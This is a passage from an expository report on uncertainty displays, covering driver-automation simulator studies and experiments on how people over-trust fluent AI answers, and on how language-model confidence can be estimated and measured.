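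*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes two early experiments with encouraging results. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) put a simple drawing of an uncertain face on the instrument panel whenever the situation was unclear to the automation. Drivers who saw it kept a longer *time to collision*, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a row of seven bars in a study with 59 drivers. Drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer but still took over faster when they had to. They seem to have used the display to judge when looking away was safe.

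#### Showing the gap to the car in front

A display can also show the driving situation and leave the driver to judge it. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2007) describes such a display for adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates to keep a set distance from the car in front. The cruise control in the study could use only about a third of the car's braking power, so it couldn't slow down enough if the car in front braked hard.

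The display was a yellow shape on a small screen, driven by three quantities:

- The *time headway*, the distance to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed, set the height of the shape's position on the screen. The shape sank as the gap shrank.
- The time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, set how tall the shape was. It grew as a collision got nearer.
- The difference in speed between the two cars set its width.

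The display showed a triangle, like a give-way sign, when the driver was closing in on the car in front or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when that car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the point at which the cruise control would run out of braking power. A driver doing 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car doing 15, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 6 seconds. If the car in front slows to 10, the headway is still 1.5 seconds at that moment, but the time to collision drops to 3 seconds and the shape grows.

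Twenty-four people drove in a simulator, some with the display and some without, while answering spoken questions about restaurants. In heavy traffic, the car in front repeatedly braked too hard for the cruise control to handle. Drivers without the display took longer to brake in the more serious failures, while those with it braked about equally fast however serious the failure was. The drivers with the display had no collisions, and those without it had five. Five is a small number, and one or two people could have had several of them, but the faster braking also suggests that the display helped.

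The other test used rain, which weakened the radar until it lost the car in front for up to five seconds. The shape on the display faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, and froze when the radar lost the car. The display made no significant difference to braking. This may be because drivers mostly switched the cruise control off in the rain, leaving few failures to compare. The display also had less information to show, because it relied on the radar, which had failed.

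#### The heartbeat display

Kunze and colleagues tested a more direct measure of the car's uncertainty and assessed the burden it placed on the driver. They showed it as an animated heart with a number, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. Thirty-four people sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet. They had all practiced in the simulator for at least half an hour and knew that the automation could fail.

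The automation failed once, in thick fog, with a stopped vehicle ahead and another car passing on the right. The takeover request came seven seconds before impact. The minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds for drivers with the heartbeat display and 1.64 seconds for drivers without it. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply, but they didn't touch the controls significantly sooner (2.09 seconds after the request, compared with 2.36). The display seems to have helped mainly by getting drivers to look at the traffic beforehand, so that they knew what to do when the request came. When the researchers froze the simulation earlier in the drive and asked about the surroundings, drivers with the display answered more questions correctly.

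Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen. Drivers without the display trusted the car as much in thick fog as in clear weather and divided their attention in much the same way. Drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, and shifted about 22% of their looking time from the tablet to the road and instruments. Drivers didn't seem to connect the fog with the chance that the car's sensors would fail unless they had the display.

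Drivers with the display rated the work as harder and solved fewer of the tablet tasks, even when the display showed the lowest uncertainty. In the run-up to the takeover, they spent 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. Several disliked having to keep checking it. Drivers can hear engine noise without having to check anything, but they may stop looking at a display after a few uneventful weeks. Helldin's drivers could spend longer on other things, so the extra effort may depend on the design. A row of bars may be easier to take in at a glance than a changing number.

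The experiment also favoured the display, because the failure came when its reading was highest. All participants experienced the same weather in the same order, and fog was the only source of uncertainty. On a real road, faded lane markings or an oddly shaped lorry might confuse a car while its display still shows a calm heartbeat.

#### Other ways to convey uncertainty

Warning drivers by touch can reduce how much they have to look at. Driessen (2019), in *Feeling Uncertain*, fitted drivers with a belt containing 16 small vibrating motors. They drove the simulated car themselves, so the belt helped them watch the traffic rather than the automation. When another vehicle was within nine seconds of a collision, the belt buzzed on the side the vehicle was coming from, and the buzz grew stronger as the remaining time decreased. If the system couldn't tell which lane the vehicle was in, the buzz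 swept back and forth across both possible directions once a second.

Drivers did better with these uncertain signals than with a cautious version that buzzed only when the system was sure. In poor visibility, they accepted the sweeping buzz about as well as the precise one. This is evidence against withholding information until it is certain, because knowing roughly where something is coming from can still help a driver who can't see.

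Numbers in driver warning displays may need particular care. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Exercise Caution When Incorporating Numeric Values into Visual Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2025) bases this advice on a simulator study of what makes drivers accept a warning system. A number is exact, but the driver has to read it and decide whether it is high, which is difficult at 70 mph.

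### The Iowa experiment

None of these displays was tested on a *silent failure*, an error that comes without warning because the system does not detect it. *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, University of Iowa, 2019) included both silent and detected failures in the same drive.

Sixty drivers aged 25 to 40 spent about 40 minutes on a simulated rural motorway. The car drove itself for most of that time while they answered trivia questions on a tablet to their right. The researchers promised an extra $15 for a good trivia score but paid it to everyone. Eight times, the car lost track of the lane markings and drifted towards the shoulder, and the driver had to take over by steering, braking or pressing a button.

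Each driver had one of three displays. The simplest showed a green road symbol while the automation was on, then a red steering wheel and an audio warning when the driver had to take over. The second added a confidence bar that was full and green, then shrank and turned yellow five seconds before the takeover request. The third added a chime to the second when the bar turned yellow. To make takeovers less predictable, the bar also turned yellow four times when nothing was wrong. It turned yellow before six real failures, so a yellow bar meant a 60% chance that the driver would have to act.

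In those six failures, both groups with a continuous bar display looked up from the tablet sooner after the takeover request than the group without one. The group whose bar came with a chime also took control significantly faster than either of the others. The silent bar didn't clearly shorten takeover time compared with the simple display, which suggests that the chime accounted for much of the faster takeover. A sound is harder to miss than a bar turning yellow when a person is absorbed in trivia.

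The researchers timed responses from the takeover request, which favoured the bar because it had already been yellow for five seconds by then and drivers were expecting the request. The advantage is still real, even though the warnings weren't equally timed, because the display is meant to give people time to prepare. Across the whole experiment, drivers took control before the request 25 times.

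Drivers without a bar appeared slightly quicker to turn the wheel, but the difference was not significant. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that these drivers grabbed the wheel by instinct, while those with a bar were better prepared. In another part of the experiment, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before half of the takeover requests. People looked up sooner when this happened but took longer to take control, so looking at the road sooner evidently did not make them ready to drive sooner.

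After the drive, the group without a bar reported trusting the automation more and feeling more comfortable with it, although they had received less information about a car that failed eight times in 40 minutes. Choosing a display by satisfaction ratings would therefore have favoured the one that left drivers less prepared. Gaspar and colleagues think the other groups' lower trust may have better matched the car's reliability.

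#### The two silent failures

In the other two failures, the car drifted just as far, but the display didn't change and no warning came. The confidence bar, for drivers who had one, stayed full and green while the car moved onto the shoulder. If a driver did nothing, the simulator jerked the car back into its lane.

Only one of the 60 drivers took control correctly and in time on both occasions. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, the driver looked up only after the jerk. In seven, the driver took control after the car had already corrected itself.

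After the drive, which included two failures of this kind, Gaspar and colleagues also asked the drivers how likely they would have been to take back control without an alert. The average answer was 3.88 on a scale from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely). That is close to the middle, so as a group they thought they had a reasonable chance. This result fits the earlier simulator studies in which drivers judged their own situation awareness poorly.

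Some features of the experiment made this result more likely. The drivers had been told to play trivia and expected to be paid for it, nobody could get hurt, and the car always recovered on its own. In a real car, fear might make more drivers watch the road. But the failures in the experiment came every few minutes, and a system that fails once a year would give people far less reason to watch for trouble.

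Gaspar and colleagues don't break down the silent failures by display, so we can't tell whether the confidence bar made them harder to notice. Drivers with a bar might have taken full green to mean they could ignore the road, or their lower trust might have kept them a little more watchful. The study does show that the bar was not enough to protect drivers in silent failures.

### How many failures the car has to detect

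An uncertainty display can help only with the failures that the car detects, so its value depends on how many of them there are. Suppose that drivers without a display catch half of all failures. With one, they catch 95% of the failures it signals but only 10% of the silent ones, because a reassuring display lets them look away. These figures are invented, but they show how the balance can shift:

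| Failures the car detects, out of 100 | Failures missed without display | Failures missed with display |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 30 | 50 | 64.5 |

With these figures, the display reduces the number of missed failures as long as the car detects at least 48 in 100. Below that, drivers would be safer without it. This result depends crucially on the assumed fall from 50% to 10%, for which the evidence is mixed. Helldin's drivers looked away for longer with a display. Kunze's drivers solved fewer tablet tasks with one, even in clear weather, but they kept glancing at the heartbeat display, so they may not have watched the road any more closely. If a display doesn't affect how well people catch silent failures, it can't increase the number they miss, and its only drawbacks are effort and distraction.

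Better detection doesn't make the remaining silent failures easier for people to catch. If a car has a problem in 100 of every 10,000 minutes, detects 90 of them and never raises a false alarm, its display is green for 9,910 minutes and wrong in 10 of those, or about one in 1,000. A driver who relies on the green display will nearly always be right, and so has little reason to watch for the problems it misses.

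A designer can avoid part of this problem by showing what the car is doing as well as its confidence level. Seppelt and Lee's yellow shape would grow as the gap to the car in front closed, whether or not the cruise control had detected a problem, as long as the radar could still detect that car. In *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019), Seppelt and Lee conclude that continuous feedback on how close the automation is to its limits can prompt drivers to act early, if the feedback takes little visual and mental effort to follow.

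That would not have been enough in Iowa, because the car had lost the lane markings, so a display of its lane position would also have been wrong. A rumble strip on the shoulder might have worked, because its grooves don't depend on a camera or software and would have made a loud noise under the tyres even while the confidence bar was still green.

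## What fluent AI answers hide from their users

When people ask another person a question or look something up with older software, they often get unplanned warnings that the answer may be wrong. For example, a colleague might pause before answering, or a search might bring up two websites that disagree. An AI assistant built on a language model removes most of these cues and weakens the rest.

### Cues from people and older software

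| Cue | What it can mean | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | The speaker is unsure | Gone: the text appears at an even pace, right or wrong |
| Clumsy wording | The writer doesn't know the subject well | Gone: grammar and vocabulary stay polished |
| Slow reply | The person is struggling or looking something up | Weaker: some models work longer on hard problems, but long answers and busy servers also cause delays |
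| Error message | The software can't handle the request | Mostly gone: the model nearly always produces an answer |
| Conflicting search results | The sources disagree | Mostly gone: the user sees one answer, though links may lead to others |

A doctor who hesitates over a question is probably less sure of the answer than usual, which gives the patient a reason to ask someone else. Such cues were never very reliable, since nervous people are often right and a practiced salesman can sound sure when he is wrong. But AI "carries few markers of doubt", says Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, in an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026). Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) make a similar point in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. A search might turn up sources that disagree and so make the user pause, whereas a chatbot gives a single,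 decisive answer.

Users can still open the links or run their own search, but they can't do this for every answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. Users therefore need a way to pick out the few answers that most need checking.

### Processing fluency

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information *processing fluency*. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth, so they are somewhat more likely to believe a statement if it is in clear type or they have seen it before. This makes some sense for familiar statements, which are easier to take in and are often familiar because they are true. But clear type and good grammar make false statements easier to take in too.

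If ease makes people believe too readily, difficulty might make them think harder. Adam Alter and colleagues tested this in 2007 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Collins (2025) reports in *The study that just won't die* that 65% of students who read the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved all three, compared with 10% of those who read them in a clear font.

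Later experiments did not support the idea that hard-to-read fonts help people solve problems. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original data from 40 participants with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, for a total of more than 7,000 participants. According to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016), the average score out of three was 1.42 with the hard font and 1.43 with the easy one. Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found no benefit at any level of cognitive ability or in any setting. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether the effect depended on people's skill with numbers and also found no benefit.

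The original result still influences advice on AI. Collins quotes a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends harder-to-read type in an AI transcription tool so that users find more mistakes.

The failed replications concern how well people reason, so they don't contradict the finding that people more readily believe what is easy to read. But they do mean that designers can't count on harder-to-read text to help users catch more errors.

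Some writers on AI assume that fluency does great harm. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that smooth interfaces lead people to mistake polish for accuracy and stop checking. They used software to sort 1,223 research papers by attitude, and it classed 67.3% of those from early 2026 as favouring effortless use. These data are evidence about researchers' interests and can't show how users behave. Orlowski objects in *In Defence of Friction* that the notice saying a model "can make mistakes" is small and easy to ignore. This is believable, but the essay reports no experiment. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) collects papers arguing that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor their own thinking, especially if they are new to a subject.

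An experiment can test the effect of style by giving people the same kind of wrong answer in different styles.

### Conversational style and false information

Liao and Sundar's Penn State study, *Chat but Verify*, involved 477 online participants who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant was highly conversational for some participants and much less so for others. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that those with the highly conversational version were more likely to find the false information credible.

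Liao and Sundar think a conversational style suppresses people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 people, they instead explained the style's effect on trust by saying it made the assistant feel more like a social presence. The effect is therefore better established than the reason for it.

The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to verify the answer. Participants had one of four versions:

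- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button they could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which they had to click to continue

The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. People who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so the optional button may not have caused all of their doubt.

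Because every participant got false information, the experiment can't show how style affects belief in true answers. A conversational style may well make true answers more credible too. If so, a blunter chatbot would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The experiment also varied how personable the assistant was, which is slightly different from how readable its text was, since even a dry encyclopedia entry can be very easy to read.

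Yazan and colleagues found a similar effect of warmth in an experiment where people could look things up. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions beside a chatbot that was either warm or neutral. The chatbot gave three right answers and three wrong ones. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot told some participants it was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a group of insects. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one.

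A browser extension recorded which websites participants visited. Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, depending mainly on their existing views of chatbots rather than on the particular answer. We would expect this if the answers carried no usable cue, because people could then rely only on their general attitude. But participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, whether or not they got it right, so they had little reason to be selective about which answers they checked.

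### How often people adopt wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how much a wrong AI answer affects people's own answers. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot that gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with equal confidence.

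People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it were more confident in their own answers overall, at 77% compared with 65% for people working alone.

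The 79.8% figure overstates the damage, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the advice. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. On average, the chatbot also helped more than it hurt. If it was right half the time, its users got about 51% of the puzzles right, still better than working alone. By the same calculation, any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised the average score, if people used it in the same way. But an average counts every error equally, and users can't treat an error that spoils dinner the same as one that harms a child.

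Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that people can resist "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting AI answers uncritically. They paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. Payment and feedback came together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Chatbot users rarely get such quick feedback, and someone who repeats a wrong date from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong.

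Marcoccia and colleagues looked at whether people would still admit they didn't know. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in online text, so the model in the study nearly always got them wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared unprompted, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Across the experiments in which nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so the AI group must have abandoned some answers that they would have got right. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it. Such reliance on advice is unusual,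 since people normally move only about a third of the way towards someone else's.

Small rewards and penalties helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question, those with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. They also consulted the AI less often.

The study design makes the AI much less reliable than real assistants. If an AI is usually right, it makes sense for people who can use it to say "I don't know" less often. Nobody has tested whether people using such an AI would still say "I don't know" to the questions it gets wrong.

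Neither paper varied how fluent the answers were. People might adopt a badly worded answer just as often, because it saves them effort or because any answer feels better than none. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trust AI, feel they have less to lose by committing to an answer, or doubt an answer less when it is fluent. The evidence that style itself matters comes from the Penn State and warm-chatbot experiments, and it concerns friendliness more than fluency.

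### How well people judge their own work with AI

Missing cues matter more because people have trouble sensing afterwards which of their answers were wrong. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people attempt 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each. The 246 people in the first study scored 13.0 on average but thought they had scored 16.5.

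Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* presents this as an effect of AI, as its title shows. But the first study compared its participants with people from an earlier project. The second study had its own groups with and without AI and promised a bonus for an accurate estimate. It recruited 500 people, and these results cover the 452 whose data the researchers analysed:

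| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| Chance that a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one | 62% | 61% |

Both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount. The last row shows how often a person's right answer had a higher confidence rating than their wrong answer, with one of each picked at random. If confidence carried no information, this would be 50%, so both groups were only slightly better than chance at sensing their mistakes.

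*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, also found no clear harm. Participants predicted their score on a final test of six questions. Those who had worked with an ordinary AI assistant underestimated their score by 0.53 points, and those who had worked without AI underestimated theirs by 0.93, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were also similar in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

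Using AI doesn't seem to make people much worse at judging their own work, but they were already bad at it. In the law-test study, AI raised people's scores by 18 percentage points, which justified some extra confidence. But their confidence in wrong answers also rose by about 10 points, which makes them less likely to check those answers. Like the drivers who didn't notice that their situation awareness had dropped, they had little sense of what they had missed. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores slightly more.

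### How AI text differs from cabin noise

Cabin noise is a good cue to speed because people notice it automatically and it is graded, continuous and physically tied to the hazard. Readers also notice a confident or friendly tone in an AI answer automatically, so a misleading tone can affect them even if they haven't decided to trust it.

Tone can also range from blunt to warm or from tentative to certain, but it doesn't necessarily change with the risk of error. An answer with a 60% chance of being right can read exactly like one with a 99.9% chance, whereas a car always sounds different at 60 mph than at 30.

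In an AI answer, a wrong interval between doses can read as smoothly as the correct dose in the sentence before it. Wording could in principle reveal such weak points as someone reads, much as a driver can hear the noise rise and know that something has changed, but here the reader has no change to notice.

The biggest difference between car noise and a chatbot's tone is that a car's motion produces its noise, whereas the truth of an answer doesn't produce its tone. The Penn State researchers could make a false health claim more or less conversational while keeping it just as false, and a company can change its chatbot's tone just as freely. An insulated car is quieter, but its noise still rises with speed, so a driver can relearn what 60 mph sounds like. A chatbot's tone doesn't change when an answer is wrong, so users can't learn to recognize errors from it.

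For the same reason, making AI text clumsier would not restore a cue to errors. Suppose a person gets one in ten written answers wrong, and writes clumsily in 40% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, 4 would be clumsy and wrong, and 9 would be clumsy and right. A clumsy answer would then have a 31% chance of being wrong, compared with about 7% for a smooth one. This invented example illustrates why a reader could reasonably use clumsiness as a cue.

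Now suppose that an AI also gets one answer in ten wrong but writes all of them smoothly. The reader knows only that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a designer made every answer clumsy, or a random half of them, that chance would still be 10%. Clumsiness is a sign of error only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A company could train a model to sound less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, but this would be a confidence display in words, only as good as the model's estimate of its own error risk.

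### The case for keeping answers smooth

One argument against worrying about lost cues is that AI models now make fewer mistakes, so people should trust them more. The experiments do lag behind the technology. GPT-4o, which solved about 68% of the law-test problems, dates from 2024. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the three models often answered correctly, and newer models have since overtaken them.

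The checking rule partly supports the argument. In the drug-dose example, checking is no longer worthwhile once the AI gets fewer than about one in 800 answers wrong. But applying the rule requires the error rate for the kind of question being asked, which may be far from the average. All three of those models failed to name the vehicle that a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user who had just received several right answers about other films would have had no obvious reason to doubt the answer about this one.

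People seem to respond to stakes they know about, but general wariness makes them check more without helping them choose which answers to check. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, most people wanted to know about a chatbot's uncertainty on health questions. Nearly half of the Penn State participants who had an optional verification button used it, and even 10-cent payments made people somewhat more careful about film trivia. But a friendlier style still made false claims more credible in the Penn State experiment, even though it was about health. In the warm-chatbot experiment, the people who always checked did so for right answers as well as wrong ones, partly because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

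Smooth text may also leave readers more attention for checking facts. Readers of clumsy text must work out what it means before they can judge whether it is true, and the font experiments suggest that this extra work doesn't improve reasoning. Even Xu and colleagues accept that effortless interfaces suit low-stakes lookups and that cluttered ones use up working memory. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people checked claims faster with a chatbot's help than by reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall. They were less accurate when the chatbot's explanation was wrong.

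But people don't necessarily use the time they save to check answers. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI, pasting in the questions and taking its answers without checking further. They had no particular reason to doubt one answer more than another. Keeping the text easy to read is still sensible, but a designer who wants people to put the saved effort into checking has to give them a reason to check a particular answer.

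## Confidence displays and how users read them

The most direct way to help users decide which answers to check is to tell them how likely each one is to be wrong. To do this, a confidence display needs an estimate of the error risk. A language model has no direct measure of whether a sentence is true, so developers have to infer the risk from other things the model produces.

### Where the estimate comes from

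A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, so developers who run the model can read off how probable each chosen token was. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word by averaging their logarithms:

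**uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)**

Suppose a model builds the word "uncertainty" from the tokens *un*, *certain* and *ty*, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%.

This score takes little compute, but companies often don't give outsiders access to the probabilities. It also measures how predictable the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A sentence about a dose might continue with "5 ml", "five millilitres" or "one teaspoon". If the model splits its probability among the three, each gets a low score even though they mean the same thing. A common myth can score highly because many people have written it down. Later training can also make the probabilities less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)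 reports that training GPT-4 on human feedback damaged the calibration of its answer probabilities, possibly because the software that scores answers during such training gives confident ones higher scores.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any chatbot and needs no access to its internals. But the score is also generated text, and it may reflect how the model usually responds more than the evidence for its answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The token probabilities behind an answer distinguish right answers from wrong ones considerably better than the stated score does.

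Developers can also put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. The answers can differ because chatbots normally choose their tokens partly at random. If seven runs out of ten give 5 ml, the confidence is 70%. Ten runs take about ten times as much computing as one, and with free text, software has to detect when differently worded answers mean the same thing. Repetition is good at exposing guesses, since a model that makes up a date will often make up a different one next time. But it doesn't expose a false claim the model has learned well, because all ten answers will repeat it.

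The most elaborate method is to train a separate estimator. Developers collect questions with known answers, record the numbers inside the model's network while it answers (its *activations*), and fit a formula that predicts from them whether the answer is right. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, describe such formulas, called *probes*, which can be as simple as a logistic regression:

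**chance of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))**

Here each *h* is an activation, and the fitting process sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe may detect uncertainty that the model's stated number leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work by Miao and Ungar (2026) in which the internal signals for calibration and stated confidence were largely separate. But a probe needs access to the model's internals and many marked answers, and one trained on exam questions may work poorly on questions about a boiler. Most existing tools that show people a model's internals are for expert auditors rather than ordinary users.

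### Confident errors and long answers

All four methods get their information from the model itself. If the model has firmly learned something false, it will assign its wording a high probability, state high confidence and give the same answer each time it is asked. A probe might catch the error, but only if it was trained on similar ones. Otherwise the display shows high confidence in a wrong answer. This is a silent failure, like the bar that stayed full and green while the Iowa car drifted onto the shoulder, and a reader who trusts the display will be less likely to catch the error than a reader without one.

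Some errors come from a mismatch between the answer and the user's situation. If a parent's bottle of medicine is stronger than the answer assumes, even a perfect estimate of whether the answer is true would not reveal the problem.

A single confidence score is hard to interpret for a long answer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A display could accurately show 95% for each claim or 60% for the whole answer, but neither number would help the reader decide which claim to check. Scoring each claim separately is more useful but harder, because software first has to divide the text into claims, and the claims may depend on one another. *U-Lens* (2026) gave participants a limited number of checks for a long answer and had them pick out the parts that most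 needed checking.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the output is right, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. To measure it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

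**calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − share right in band b|**

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. A result of zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on how wide the bands are.

*Discrimination* is how well the signal separates right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure, known as AUROC, picks one right and one wrong answer at random and asks how often the right one has the higher score:

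**discrimination = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)**

On this measure, a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1. The people in the previous section who worked on law-test problems scored about 0.6 when judging their own answers.

The difference matters a lot when users choose which answers to check. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and gets eight right. One display puts 80% beside every answer, while another puts 99% beside the right answers and 90% beside the wrong ones.

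| | Same score for all | Lower score for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown for the eight right answers | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence shown for the two wrong answers | 80% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.19 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average squared error (Brier score) | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Errors found by checking the two lowest-scored answers | 0.4 on average | 2 |

The display that shows 80% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. It does supply the *p* in the checking rule, so the user can work out that a dose is worth checking and a recipe isn't. However, a user with ten doses would have to check all ten. The other display's scores for the wrong answers are much too high, yet a user who checks the answers with the two lowest scores finds both errors.

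The *Brier score* in the table is a common way to grade confidence. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. These two very different displays get almost the same score because it combines calibration and discrimination.

Poor calibration is also the easier of the two faults to fix. A company that has recorded how often its "90%" answers are right can relabel them with that figure, which should hold as long as new questions resemble the old ones. If every answer has the same score, relabelling can't help users tell which answers are more likely to be right.

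### How well 2026 models judge themselves

Some models can now estimate how likely their answers are to be correct about as well as a careful person can. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word from a well-known book, or for something the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

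Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is too small a sample to represent people in general. Guessing every time and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. A model can do that badly even when most of its answers are right. For example, one that gets 80% right but claims certainty about all of them scores 0.2.

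Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models at the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 spread its confidence over the whole range, gave higher numbers to the answers it got right, and was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so a company that switches its users to a smaller, cheaper model may also give them a worse confidence signal.

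How a model's calibration varies with question difficulty matters more to users than its average calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions of varying difficulty. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. But most were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. People show the same "hard-easy effect", in which accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

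Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. They asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables give the true chance. The models' average confidence that a guess would be within one year was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this task than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The hard-easy effect was weaker in the reasoning models but still present. A display based on the models' stated confidence would overstate it most on the questions where the model is most often wrong.

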